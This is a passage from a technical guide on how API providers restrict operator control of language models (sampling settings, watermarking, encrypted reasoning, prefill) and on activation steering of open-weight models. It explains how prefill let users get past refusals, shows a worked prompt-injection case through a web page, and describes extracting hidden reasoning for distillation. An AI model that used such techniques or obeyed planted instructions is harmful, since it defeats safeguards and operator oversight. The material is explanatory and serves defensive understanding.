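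Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the output matrices of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20. They also determined the hidden dimension d of the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated it at about 4,096. Neither group obtained the rest of the weights, so their results were not enough to run a copy of any of these models.

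After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the method harder to use. Finlayson and colleagues also saw a benefit in the leak, because customers can use the fingerprint to detect when a provider replaces a model without announcing it. By restricting token probabilities, providers protected their designs but also took this check away from customers.

### How access narrowed in 2025 and 2026

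Anthropic began with a small restriction on Claude Opus 4.1, which let developers adjust either temperature or top-p but not both (*Release Notes*, 2025). Amazon's documentation had previously advised the same thing without requiring it. Anthropic repeated the rule in its migration guide for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) document the later changes.

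| Release | Model | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Rejects temperature and top-p together |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rejects temperature and top-p together |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Rejects any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Same as Opus 4.7 |
| 30 June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Same as Opus 4.7 |
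| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | No custom temperature or top-p, no log probabilities |
| 7 October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can reject temperature, top-p and top-k |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three settings for Claude Fable 5.2, which followed on 9 November. Anthropic had already removed them from its Python library in August. Its newer models also no longer support prefill, which let an operator write the beginning of the model's answer, and most can no longer be forced to call a tool.

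OpenAI lists its restriction only for GPT-6 Astra. Its changelog entries for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna and for the GPT-6.2 models don't mention sampling, so an operator should test each model before relying on a setting. Similar restrictions predate Astra. Microsoft warned users that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models didn't support the same parameters as other chat models.

Google's documentation shows that operators have more control over at least one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An example in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the model's temperature to zero and requests output in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The example doesn't show whether later Gemini models accept the same settings.

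Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a reason in these notices. The 2024 findings are a good reason to withhold log probabilities, but they don't explain the removal of the temperature control, which reveals nothing further about the output matrix. They explain Anthropic's decision even less, because its API never returned log probabilities. Providers may find that models trained to reason at length work best at one setting.

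Whether a request to Opus 4.7 with a custom temperature fails depends on its route. A request sent directly to Anthropic returns an error. The support thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400* reports that requests from Cursor, a code editor that builds on such models, also failed through Amazon's cloud because Cursor was still sending a temperature. OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, ignores the setting, so the request succeeds. This is worse than an error for a safety test, because a tester who sets the temperature to zero still gets randomly varying answers and may blame a prompt edit for differences that are due to chance.

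Some older Claude models still accept non-default temperature, top-p and top-k values. A footnote about such values in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Opus 4.6, 4.5 and 3, Sonnet 4.6 and 4.5, and Haiku 4.5, which implies that these models accept them. Operators lose this access as the models retire. Anthropic withdrew Opus 4.1 in August and scheduled Sonnet 4.5's retirement from its API for 30 November 2026.

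Instead of the sampling settings, Anthropic offers an effort setting with five levels, from low to max, that controls how much the model thinks before and during its answer. Anthropic calls it the primary control for steering Opus 5. It affects cost and quality, but operators cannot use it to ban a word, read a token's probability or make a test repeatable.

### The guarantee that remains

Operators of Claude models can still constrain the output format. Anthropic offers JSON outputs, which make the answer fit a schema, and strict tool use, which does the same for the inputs of a tool call. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic recommends both to developers who need tool inputs guaranteed to match their schema.

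For the shop, this may be the most useful decoding control. Its schema could require a field called "decision" with three permitted values: "approve", "refuse" and "escalate". The model then can't return any other decision or add a promise in that field, and the shop's program can act on the value without interpreting prose. But the schema doesn't make the decision correct. If a customer talks the model into approving a late return, the output is still a valid "approve". If the schema has a free-text field for a message to the customer, the model can promise anything there.

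The guarantee also applies only to answers the model completes. On Fable 5.2, hidden thinking counts towards the output limit, so a request with a low limit can end before the model has written any text. A safety classifier run by Anthropic can also stop the request and return a refusal. The shop's program has to handle both cases, preferably by passing the customer to a person.

Organisations that encrypt their data on Anthropic's platform with keys they manage themselves can use strict tool use and JSON outputs on Opus 5.5, but not on Fable 5.2. On Fable 5.2 they have no guarantee that the output will fit the required format, so they have to check it in their own code and ask again if it doesn't.

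OpenAI has built a separate product for the same need, the Decisions API, which it released for general use on 22 October 2026. The API runs on GPT-6 Luna, returns typed answers instead of free text, and accepts up to 400 questions in one request.

### Anthropic's text watermark

In August 2026, while operators were losing their sampling settings, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text during decoding. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method. A model often has several suitable next words, and ordinarily a random number decides between them. With the watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether a text matches the choices the key would produce.

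Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the general idea in 2022, and his scheme is simpler to describe. For each candidate token i, the software uses a key and the preceding words to generate a number r_i between 0 and 1 that looks random. It then picks the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the token's probability.

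If the three tokens with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have numbers r of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, the formula gives about 0.35, 0.65 and practically zero, so the second token wins. Over many positions, each token still wins exactly as often as its probability requires, but the winners tend to have high numbers. The average r of a winning token with probability p is 1/(1 + p), which is 0.81 for a probability of 0.24. In text written without the key, the average is 0.5, and the difference becomes clear over a long passage.

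The formula also shows that a watermark fails when only one word is possible, because p is then close to 1 and the average is 0.5, the same as in unmarked text. Anthropic therefore expects a weaker mark in factual passages and code, and little or none when Claude has only corrected somebody's grammar. Short texts contain too few choices for a reliable result. Light editing probably leaves some of the mark, while a complete rewrite removes it.

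Anthropic reports that its internal tests found watermarking had no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also cites a trial in which Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in user ratings. Both companies were testing systems they wanted to deploy, but the results are plausible because a method that only replaces the source of randomness doesn't change the token probabilities.

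The immediate reason for the watermark is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 carried the mark from their release on 1 September 2026, and on 3 November Anthropic announced it for older models, including Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Operators don't have to change their requests, and the mark also appears in text from Claude models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

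On the six older models that still accept sampling settings, a non-default value can make the watermark unreliable. On the newer models, only the provider can control sampling. Protecting the watermark is a practical reason to remove the settings, although Anthropic had removed them from Opus 4.7 four months before it announced the watermark.

Most operators cannot check for the watermark themselves. Anthropic's detector is still in private preview, with access given to regulators, law enforcement, journalists, researchers and similar organisations, and to selected companies that need it to meet their own duties under the Act. The watermark is public knowledge, but a provider could also use the same step to favour certain words without telling anyone, and a customer who receives no probabilities would be unlikely to notice.

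## Conversation history and hidden reasoning in the Claude and GPT APIs

Operators who manage the conversation history themselves send the whole conversation to the model with every request, including the assistant's earlier replies. They can edit those replies or add ones the model never wrote. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted what operators could do with the model's side of a conversation, especially the reasoning that current models write before they answer.

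### Writing part of the model's answer

With prefill, an operator ended its request with the first words of the answer, and the model continued from there. The shop could use this to get a decision in a format its program could read. On a model that rejects prefill, the shop has to ask for that format another way.

| Part of the request | With prefill | Without prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Can I return the kettle I bought in May? | Same |
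| Start of the answer, written by the shop | `{"decision": "` | None |
| Output format | None | Schema with a "decision" field and three permitted values |
| Text the model produces | `refuse"}` | `{"decision": "refuse"}` |

For this purpose the shop loses nothing, because a schema guarantees the format of a completed answer, while prefill only made the correct format likely. Other uses of prefill have no exact replacement. With prefill, an operator could resume an answer that had hit the output limit, keep a fictional character's voice consistent, or begin a reply to an angry customer with a sentence its lawyers had approved. The operator can now ask for that sentence in the prompt, or have its own program print it above the answer, but then the model may not continue naturally from it.

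Prefill also let customers get around refusals, because it let them choose the first few words of the model's answer, where much of its tendency to refuse can lie. Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request with "Sure, here is how" in 1% of attempts, and gives real help in 80% of the answers that open that way. Through this opening, it helps in 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8% of attempts. If an attacker prefills that opening, the model helps in 80% of attempts.

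The ban on prefill covers only the answer in progress. An operator can still write complete earlier replies in the assistant's name, for instance as worked examples. It can also edit out a refund the assistant wrongly promised, so that the promise doesn't influence later replies, or delete from the history a web page that turned out to contain hidden instructions. The reasoning that now accompanies the visible text has made these repairs harder.

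### The changes of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced the main changes with new models.

| Date (2026) | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Rejects prefill |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Accepts new system messages during a conversation |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Always has reasoning on and never returns the raw text |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Rejects forced tool use; for new accounts, checks that nothing before a reasoning block has changed |
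| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Accepts changes of reasoning effort during a conversation |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Always has reasoning on; rejects forced tool use |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Applies the check on earlier text to every account |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Lose their earlier reasoning if the operator edits the text before it |

With forced tool use, an operator could require the model to call a tool, or one particular tool, first. The shop could have made every answer begin with a search of the returns policy. On Fable 5.1, it can only offer the tools and let the model choose, or forbid tool calls. Strict tool use still guarantees that any call has the right form, but not that the model makes one. The shop can still guarantee a search by running it in its own program and adding the result to the context. Anthropic doesn't explain the restriction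 in its release notes. One likely reason is that a model forced to begin its answer with a tool call can't reason first.

### From readable reasoning to encrypted blocks

A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers. Anthropic describes how Claude restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons approaches that fail. This text can warn an operator about problems that don't show in the answer. For example, the shop's assistant might write in its reasoning that a customer is probably lying about a purchase date, then politely approve the return.

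According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic still encrypted some passages of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning before returning them. An operator could send an encrypted passage back with the next request, and Anthropic's servers would decrypt it so that the model could continue from it.

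Reasoning is now normally encrypted. By default, Opus 5 returns a reasoning block (which Anthropic calls a thinking block) with an empty text field and a signature, a string of characters that the operator cannot read. The operator can request a summary in place of the empty text, but Anthropic bills the hidden reasoning as output either way. Opus 5 lets operators turn reasoning off at effort levels up to "high", although the model then sometimes writes a tool call as ordinary text, which the operator's program won't carry out. Opus 5.5 removed the option to turn reasoning off.

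OpenAI's API also omits its reasoning models' reasoning tokens from the output, as OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains, but these tokens take up room in the context and operators pay for them. Operators can request summaries of the reasoning, including a "concise" kind introduced in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*.

A summary is much weaker evidence than the reasoning itself. It can omit something a reviewer needs, and the operator has no original to compare it with. Summaries can also come back empty, as a developer reported in the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*. Another participant reproduced the fault on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. An operator whose safety review depended on those summaries would have had nothing to review until OpenAI fixed the fault.

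### How the check on earlier text works

Even before Fable 5.1, Claude's API rejected reasoning blocks that an operator had edited, reordered or partly removed. The new check also covers the text before each block, called its prefix.

Suppose the shop's assistant has answered a customer three times, with one reasoning block for each answer, and fetched a web page between the first and second answers. The shop then deletes the page from the history and sends a fourth request. Anthropic uses each block's signature to check the system prompt, the list of tools and the messages that came before the block. The first block passes because it came before the page, but the second and third fail because the model wrote them with the page in its context.

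Reasoning blocks are not part of the compared text, but each one records which block came before it. The shop can therefore remove the oldest block or the oldest two. If it removes only the second, the third becomes invalid.

By default, the API rejects the whole request and returns an error that names the first failing block. Retrying the same request produces the same error. An operator can choose a setting that drops the failing block and every reasoning block after it. The request then succeeds, and the response lists the dropped blocks. In large batch jobs, dropping is the default.

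The API drops a reasoning block without returning an error when another model wrote it and the current model cannot read it. On Anthropic's own API, a conversation that moves from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 keeps its reasoning, but one that moves back loses the reasoning Fable 5.2 wrote. On Fable 5.2 and several other recent models, the API also drops reasoning that came from an unrelated account.

After reasoning blocks are dropped, the model still has the visible conversation but not the reasoning behind it. Suppose the assistant had reasoned that the kettle was out of its returns period but might qualify under the rule for faulty goods, and had only written "Could you send me a photo?" It would have to work out again why it had asked for the photo, and might reach a different conclusion. Repeating 10,000 tokens of reasoning would also cost 40 cents at Fable 5.2's standard price. For this reason,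 Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the notice that announced the policy, recommends dropping blocks only as a stopgap.

The check applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies by default only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. The same request to Opus 5.5 can therefore get an answer from an older account and an error from a newer one. Operators with older accounts can opt in to the check to test their software before moving to a newer model.

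### What operators can use instead

Many programs edited earlier text for ordinary reasons, such as updating the time in the system prompt. Anthropic has added features that serve most of these purposes without changing earlier text.

| Change between two requests | Later reasoning blocks | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Add messages at the end | Stay valid | None needed |
| Change the effort level or output limit | Stay valid | None needed |
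| Rewrite the system prompt | Fail | System message during the conversation |
| Delete the previous turn's reminder | Fail | Reminder that expires after one turn |
| Add, edit or remove an ordinary tool | Fail | Tool change during the conversation |
| Summarise old turns but keep recent reasoning | Fail | Compaction by the provider |
| Delete an old tool result | Fail | Context editing by the provider |
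| Link to an image that has since changed | Fail | Uploaded copy of the image |

A system message added during a conversation has the same authority as the original system prompt. If the shop suspects fraud halfway through a chat, it can add the system message "Do not approve any return in this conversation." It can also remove the refund tool, but its own program should block refunds either way.

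Expiring reminders help when a model follows a rule less reliably as the conversation grows. Suppose the shop adds a 30-token reminder of its refund rule on each of 100 turns. If every copy stays in the context, the reminders add 30 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 151,500 input tokens over the conversation. With expiring reminders, the model's input includes only the newest copy on each turn, which adds 3,000 tokens in total. The shop must still send the old copies in the history, but it isn't charged for them and they don't reach the model.

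Compaction replaces old turns with a summary when a conversation gets too long. Anthropic lets operators supply their own instructions for the summary, so the shop could require it to keep every refund decision. Operators can also write the summary themselves, most simply by starting a new conversation with one message that contains the summary and the next instruction. This leaves no old reasoning that could fail the check, and Anthropic reports that it performs about as well as more elaborate schemes for most workloads. A summary is a poor way to clean up a contaminated conversation because the model that writes it also receives the hidden instructions and may carry them over.

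Operators can now also change the effort setting between turns. The shop might use low effort for questions about opening hours and high effort for a disputed return. On Claude, the operator puts the change in a system message. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a separate "configuration update" for the same purpose. OpenAI also lets an application send GPT-6 more user instructions while the model is working, so a person who sees an agent going wrong can correct it before it finishes.

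### GPT-6.2 and edits to earlier text

OpenAI adopted a similar rule with GPT-6.2 in the Responses API, which operators must use for tool calls. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the API drops reasoning after an edit to the conversation's history, a change of end user or organisation, or certain changes of model, including downgrades. OpenAI warns that this can make answers worse and that the model may use more tokens to repeat its work. It advises developers to check their software for edits to earlier developer messages and tool calls.

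Dropping the reasoning keeps the product running, whereas Claude's default error stops it. The error may be better for a safety-critical product, because an operator notices a failed request at once but may take weeks to notice that its assistant has become slightly worse in conversations with edited histories.

GPT-6.2 also changed where the API puts the operator's top-level instructions, a separate field that many developers use as a system prompt. They now come after the conversation. OpenAI recommends this field for guidance that applies to one request, and a developer message at the beginning for permanent rules. An operator that upgrades without reading the guide will send the same instructions, but the model will receive them in a different position, so the operator should repeat its safety tests. The guide also tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and log probabilities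 for both GPT-6.2 models.

### The providers' reasons and developers' complaints

Anthropic's stated reason is distillation, the training of one model on another's output. A company copying Claude's abilities would especially want its reasoning, which shows how it reaches an answer. Anthropic encrypts that reasoning, but its servers must decrypt a block before the model can use it. A user could change the conversation that precedes the block to get Claude to print the block's contents. Anthropic says this technique is common and publicly documented, and that distillers use it on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts. It also says that models trained this way can acquire dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards.

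The explanation fits the design of the check, which stops users from taking reasoning written under one set of instructions and placing it under another. A user can still add "print your earlier reasoning" at the end, because the check allows additions. Anthropic relies on the model's training and on classifiers that can block such requests. Its notice gives no figures for how much distillation the check prevents, and Anthropic has a commercial interest as well as a safety interest in keeping the model's reasoning from competitors.

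OpenAI mentions only answer quality and cheaper caching in its guide. Caching lets a provider reuse its computation for unchanged text. This explains why operators should leave earlier text alone, but not why the API should drop reasoning when the end user changes. That rule looks more like a protection against copying or leaks.

Developers have complained mainly that they cannot tell what the model receives. In *Responses API Context Management*, a developer moving to OpenAI's newer API found that, according to one OpenAI document, operators could discard older reasoning except around tool calls, while according to another, the model wouldn't see reasoning from older turns even if the operator sent it. Another developer found that GPT-5.4 accepted a setting for keeping reasoning from all turns and GPT-5.2 rejected it, although the API reference didn't mention the difference (*New Responses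 reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*). Both complaints predate GPT-6.2. This uncertainty matters for safety because an operator cannot explain a bad answer without knowing what the model received. Anthropic's list of dropped blocks partly solves this problem, and its *Troubleshooting thinking* lists the reasoning settings each model rejects.

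### Repairs and abuses that have become harder

Suppose the shop discovers that the web page from the earlier example contained an instruction to approve all returns. The shop can replace the page with a short note, discard everything that followed, and let the model continue from there. The remaining reasoning passes the check because nothing before it has changed. The check makes it hard to delete the page and keep the later reasoning, but the shop shouldn't want to keep that reasoning, since the model wrote it after reading the instruction. The shop must add a record of any refund already paid, or the assistant may pay it again.

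Anthropic's own tools are less suited to this repair. Context editing can remove old tool results by rule, but the reasoning that followed them remains valid and may still contain the attacker's idea. A new system message can warn the model to ignore the page, but the page stays in the context. The most awkward case is a long task in which hours of good work followed an early contaminated result. The operator can no longer cut out the bad result and keep the rest of the reasoning, so it must either redo the work or continue with reasoning it cannot inspect.

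An operator of Fable 5.2 cannot read the model's full reasoning and has no substitute for it. The operator cannot search the raw text for signs of deception, or test whether a suspicious thought caused an action by removing that thought and running the rest again. On a closed model, only the provider can do this, so the operator has to rely on whatever monitoring the provider runs. With an open-weight model, the operator can read and change every token of the reasoning.

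The same restrictions also hinder misuse. An attacker can no longer write the opening of Claude's answer on models that reject prefill. Somebody who steals a transcript gets encrypted reasoning that won't work in an unrelated account. This also protects customers, because reasoning can contain private information that never appears in an answer. Distillers who lose an account can't simply move their collected reasoning to a new one. They can still train on visible answers, and an attacker with API access can still invent earlier replies in which the assistant agreed to help.

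## Changing activations: steering open-weight models and Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge on its website for 24 hours. When users asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024) reports in *Golden Gate Claude* that its first suggested name for a pet pelican was "Golden Gate".

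According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the company's researchers found a combination of neurons that becomes active when the model reads about the Golden Gate Bridge or receives a picture of it. They turned this activity up while the model was answering, without writing a new system prompt or fine-tuning the model. Visitors to the site clicked a bridge icon and typed a question, but they could not pick another concept or turn the strength down.

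A company that runs an open-weight model can make such changes itself. IBM's plugin vLLM-Hook lets developers inspect and alter a model's activations while the serving engine vLLM runs it. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes a hypothetical bank whose assistant names a rival's product in 1% of its recommendations. The bank would load the faulty answers into the tool, which would look for the internal connections behind the error and apply a correction to later requests. One of the plugin's developers says this adds almost no overhead, but IBM reports no test of how many errors such a correction removes. EasySteer, the vLLM extension by Xu and colleagues, comes with ready-made steering vectors for eight uses, including refusals, factual accuracy and writing style.

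### Computing a steering vector

Suppose the shop runs an open-weight model and wants its assistant to apologise more readily when an order goes wrong. It collects one set of replies that apologise and another set that don't, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. It then averages each set and subtracts one average from the other:

v = m_plus − m_minus

Anything the two sets have in common, such as the subject of parcels and refunds, largely cancels out in the subtraction. What remains is the direction in which apologetic replies differ from the others. While the model answers a customer, the serving program adds a multiple of this vector to the activation h:

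h' = h + a·v

The number a sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model the other way.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the apologetic replies average (2, 1) and the others average (0, 1), then v = (2, 0). The second number is the same in both averages, so steering doesn't change it. With a = 1, an activation of (0.5, 3) becomes (2.5, 3).

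The shop could also remove the direction altogether. It first divides v by its length to get the unit vector u = (1, 0), then measures how far the activation extends along u, and subtracts that part:

h' = h − (h·u)u

Here h·u is 0.5, so (0.5, 3) becomes (0, 3). This operation, called projection, has no strength setting, and applying it to a weight matrix makes the change permanent.

Removing a direction does not always return activations to normal. If the averages had been (3, 1) and (1, 1), v would still be (2, 0), but ordinary replies would have a first number of about 1. Projection would set that number to 0, which is further from an apology than the shop's ordinary replies.

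The examples also have to differ only in the intended way. If the apologetic replies happen to be longer, v will partly reflect length, and the steered assistant may become wordier as well as more apologetic. Persona vectors, which researchers working with Anthropic published in 2025, reduce this problem by generating the examples systematically. Heyman and Vandeputte describe the procedure for a trait such as sycophancy. The software writes five instructions that encourage the trait, five that discourage it, and 20 questions. The model answers each question ten times under each instruction, which gives 1,000 answers of each kind. A second model then discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour.

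### Choosing the layer, strength and position

A steering vector's effect depends on the layer where it is added. At the last layer, which is the easiest to analyse, adding a·v to the activation h changes the logits from Wh to Wh + aWv, if we ignore a normalising step. The addition is the same at every position in the answer, so steering there is a fixed logit bias. At an earlier layer, later blocks process the altered activation together with the rest of the context, so the same vector can affect "sorry" in one sentence and "refund" in another.

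Steering at too early a layer can also fail, because the network may not have computed the relevant meaning yet. Researchers usually try several layers and keep the best. In each of two Gemma models, difference vectors worked better at the earlier of the two layers tested. Middle to late layers worked best for controlling who may receive medical information.

A steering vector has to be strong enough to visibly change the model's behaviour, but making it stronger can worsen the answer and override what the customer asked. When Xu and colleagues applied a happiness vector to a model asked to comfort someone whose dog had died, it called the loss "a very special and joyful occasion".

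The operator must also choose which tokens to steer. The serving program can change the activations for the customer's question, the answer, or both, and EasySteer can restrict the change to particular positions or tokens. The usual method adds the same vector at every token, including those where tone is irrelevant, such as the digits of an order number.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A difference vector requires examples of a behaviour the operator already has in mind. Anthropic instead found its bridge feature with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network trained to represent a model's activations as combinations of many possible features. Google has publicly released sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, including one that represents activations of 2,304 numbers using about 16,000 features.

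The autoencoder's encoder turns an activation h into a list z of feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by its strength. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the number of active features. As a result, only a few features are active for any token, and many of them correspond to something a person can name.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe how to steer with such a feature. The software fixes the feature's strength at a chosen value, rebuilds the activation, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. Because the decoder only adds and multiplies, this procedure reduces to

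h' = h + (c − z_f)·d_f

where z_f is the feature's current strength, c is the chosen value and d_f is the feature's direction. If the bridge feature has a strength of 3 and the software fixes it at 10, the activation moves by seven times the bridge direction. If the feature already has a strength of 10, nothing changes. Fixing it at 0 removes its contribution.

Someone still has to work out what each feature means. Developers often have a language model read the passages where a feature is active and write a label, but a feature that responds to text about a subject may not make the model write about that subject. The list of features is also incomplete, so the shop might find one for apologies but none for unauthorised refund promises.

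A related method sets the values of individual neurons instead of features. In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for the smallest set of neurons that would keep its next word the same when they edited the prompt. On sentences from film reviews, they needed 1.5 neurons on average and succeeded for 92% of the edited prompts. Setting the three neurons with the largest measured contributions succeeded for only 46%. They set each neuron to 6.5 times the highest value they had recorded for it. They mostly tested a single next word, so the result is weak evidence about whole answers.

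### Prompts and steering vectors in AxBench

Golden Gate Claude reliably mentioned the bridge, but often instead of answering the question. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a steered model can bring in a concept while still following ordinary instructions, such as writing a short text. The researchers used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. For each concept, they generated 72 texts that contained it and 72 that didn't, and used these to compute or train the steering methods.

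GPT-4o mini wrote the prompts used for comparison, and a language model judged the answers. Each answer received 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i), and for fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any of them was 0. An answer with 2, 1 and 2 points scores 1.5, and a fluent essay about the bridge that ignores the question scores 0.

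| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit to activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of mean activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each vector and picked the best one using half of the instructions, then scored it on the other half, so a badly chosen strength doesn't explain the low scores. Raising the strength made every steering method worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers, the concept also began to appear less often beyond a certain strength, presumably because the text was becoming incoherent.

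Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference vectors scored 0.24 on both. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect simple vectors to catch up on larger models. Although the difference vectors steered poorly, they worked well as probes, which only read activations, and were very good at detecting whether a text contained a concept.

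The low score for sparse autoencoders partly reflects bad labels, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by relabelling the features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by subject. They matched each tag to features that were active in posts with that tag and inactive in others, then discarded features that had little influence on the model's output. Steering with the remaining features scored nearly as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but still worse than prompting.

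Some of that improvement probably comes from selection, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches, while AxBench drew its concepts at random. Their result is encouraging for an operator whose subject has a good feature. They also object that prompting has an unfair advantage in this test, since Gemma's developers trained it to follow instructions. The objection is reasonable for the science of steering, but an operator choosing a method has no reason to give up that advantage.

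### Steering that imitates a prompt

If prompts work better than vectors, a vector might improve by copying what a prompt does to the activations. An instruction affects some tokens far more than others, so the method by Heyman and Vandeputte, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), calculates a separate strength for each token from the activation itself:

h' = h + a·max(0, h·w + b)·v

Training sets the vector v, the list of numbers w and the number b. The model first answers questions under a prompt that produces the desired behaviour. The software then runs the model on the same answers without the prompt and adjusts v, w and b until the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. The model's own weights stay fixed.

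With v = (2, 0) again, a = 1, w = (0, 1) and b = −2, a token with the activation (0.5, 3) gets a strength of 3 − 2 = 1, so its activation becomes (2.5, 3). A token with the activation (0.5, 1) gets a strength of max(0, −1) = 0, so its activation stays the same.

Heyman and Vandeputte compared the method with persona vectors on three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Stronger steering usually makes a trait more visible but the text less coherent, so they adjusted every method to match the coherence of prompting. They then scored how strongly the traits appeared, out of 100.

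| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Choosing the strength token by token helped a lot when only one layer was steered. With steering in every layer, constant vectors trained the same way did about as well, so most of the remaining gain came from imitating the prompt in all layers. PSR in all layers also beat prompting on the two AxBench subsets that Heyman and Vandeputte used, by 0.87 to 0.73 on the smaller Gemma model and by 1.12 to 1.08 on the larger one. On the smaller model, its answers contained the concept more often but were noticeably less relevant to the question.

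The approach is limited on formatting instructions such as "include two sections", which the test included, because a single vector for "several sections" can't specify how many. With a prompt alone, four models followed between 62% and 86% of the formatting instructions. Adding the one-layer version of PSR to the prompt, this time trained to make the desired answers more probable, raised the range to between 83% and 93%, but coherence fell by up to six points out of 100.

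For an operator with open weights, combining prompting and steering is probably most practical. PSR needs a working prompt to learn from, so the operator still has to write one. Once trained, PSR can shorten the context, and it lets the operator adjust the behaviour by changing a number instead of rewriting the prompt.

### Side effects on the rest of the answer

The persona and AxBench tests scored coherence, but a steering vector can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to affect. Si and colleagues tested for this by applying difference vectors to four models. One vector was meant to make the models refuse harmful requests. Following earlier work, they used a strength of 2 at layer 13 on the three smaller models and a later layer on the largest. A judge model rated the general quality of the answers out of 10.

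| Model | Harmful requests refused, unsteered | Harmful requests refused, steered | Answer quality, unsteered | Answer quality, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.5% | 75.0% | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.5% | 98.5% | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5% | 85.5% | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0% | 84.0% | 9.0 | 8.6 |

The vector lowered the quality of every model's answers and made the two newer models refuse fewer harmful requests. The system prompt that had raised Mistral's refusal rate to 90% lowered its quality score only to 7.8. However, the vector reduced the success rate of one automated attack on Mistral from 76% to 10.5%, while the prompt reduced it to 61%.

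A second vector, meant to make answers more truthful, reduced Mistral's quality score to 1.7. The model's accuracy on a test of bias fell from 87% to 69%, but its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at 55.6%. Errors can build up in a longer answer because each word depends on the steered words before it, whereas a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter. An operator who checks a steered model only with multiple-choice questions could miss the damage.

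Settings also transferred badly between models. Another method in the study, which edits activations by projection, lowered Llama 2 7B's quality score by about 0.3 points. On Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers had to choose new settings, and the quality score dropped to 1.0. More careful tuning might have avoided this, so the figures are better evidence of how fragile steering is than of how well it can work. An operator that replaces its model can reuse a system prompt much more easily than steering vectors, which it must recompute and test again because another network's activations have different meanings and often a different length.

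### Different permissions for different users

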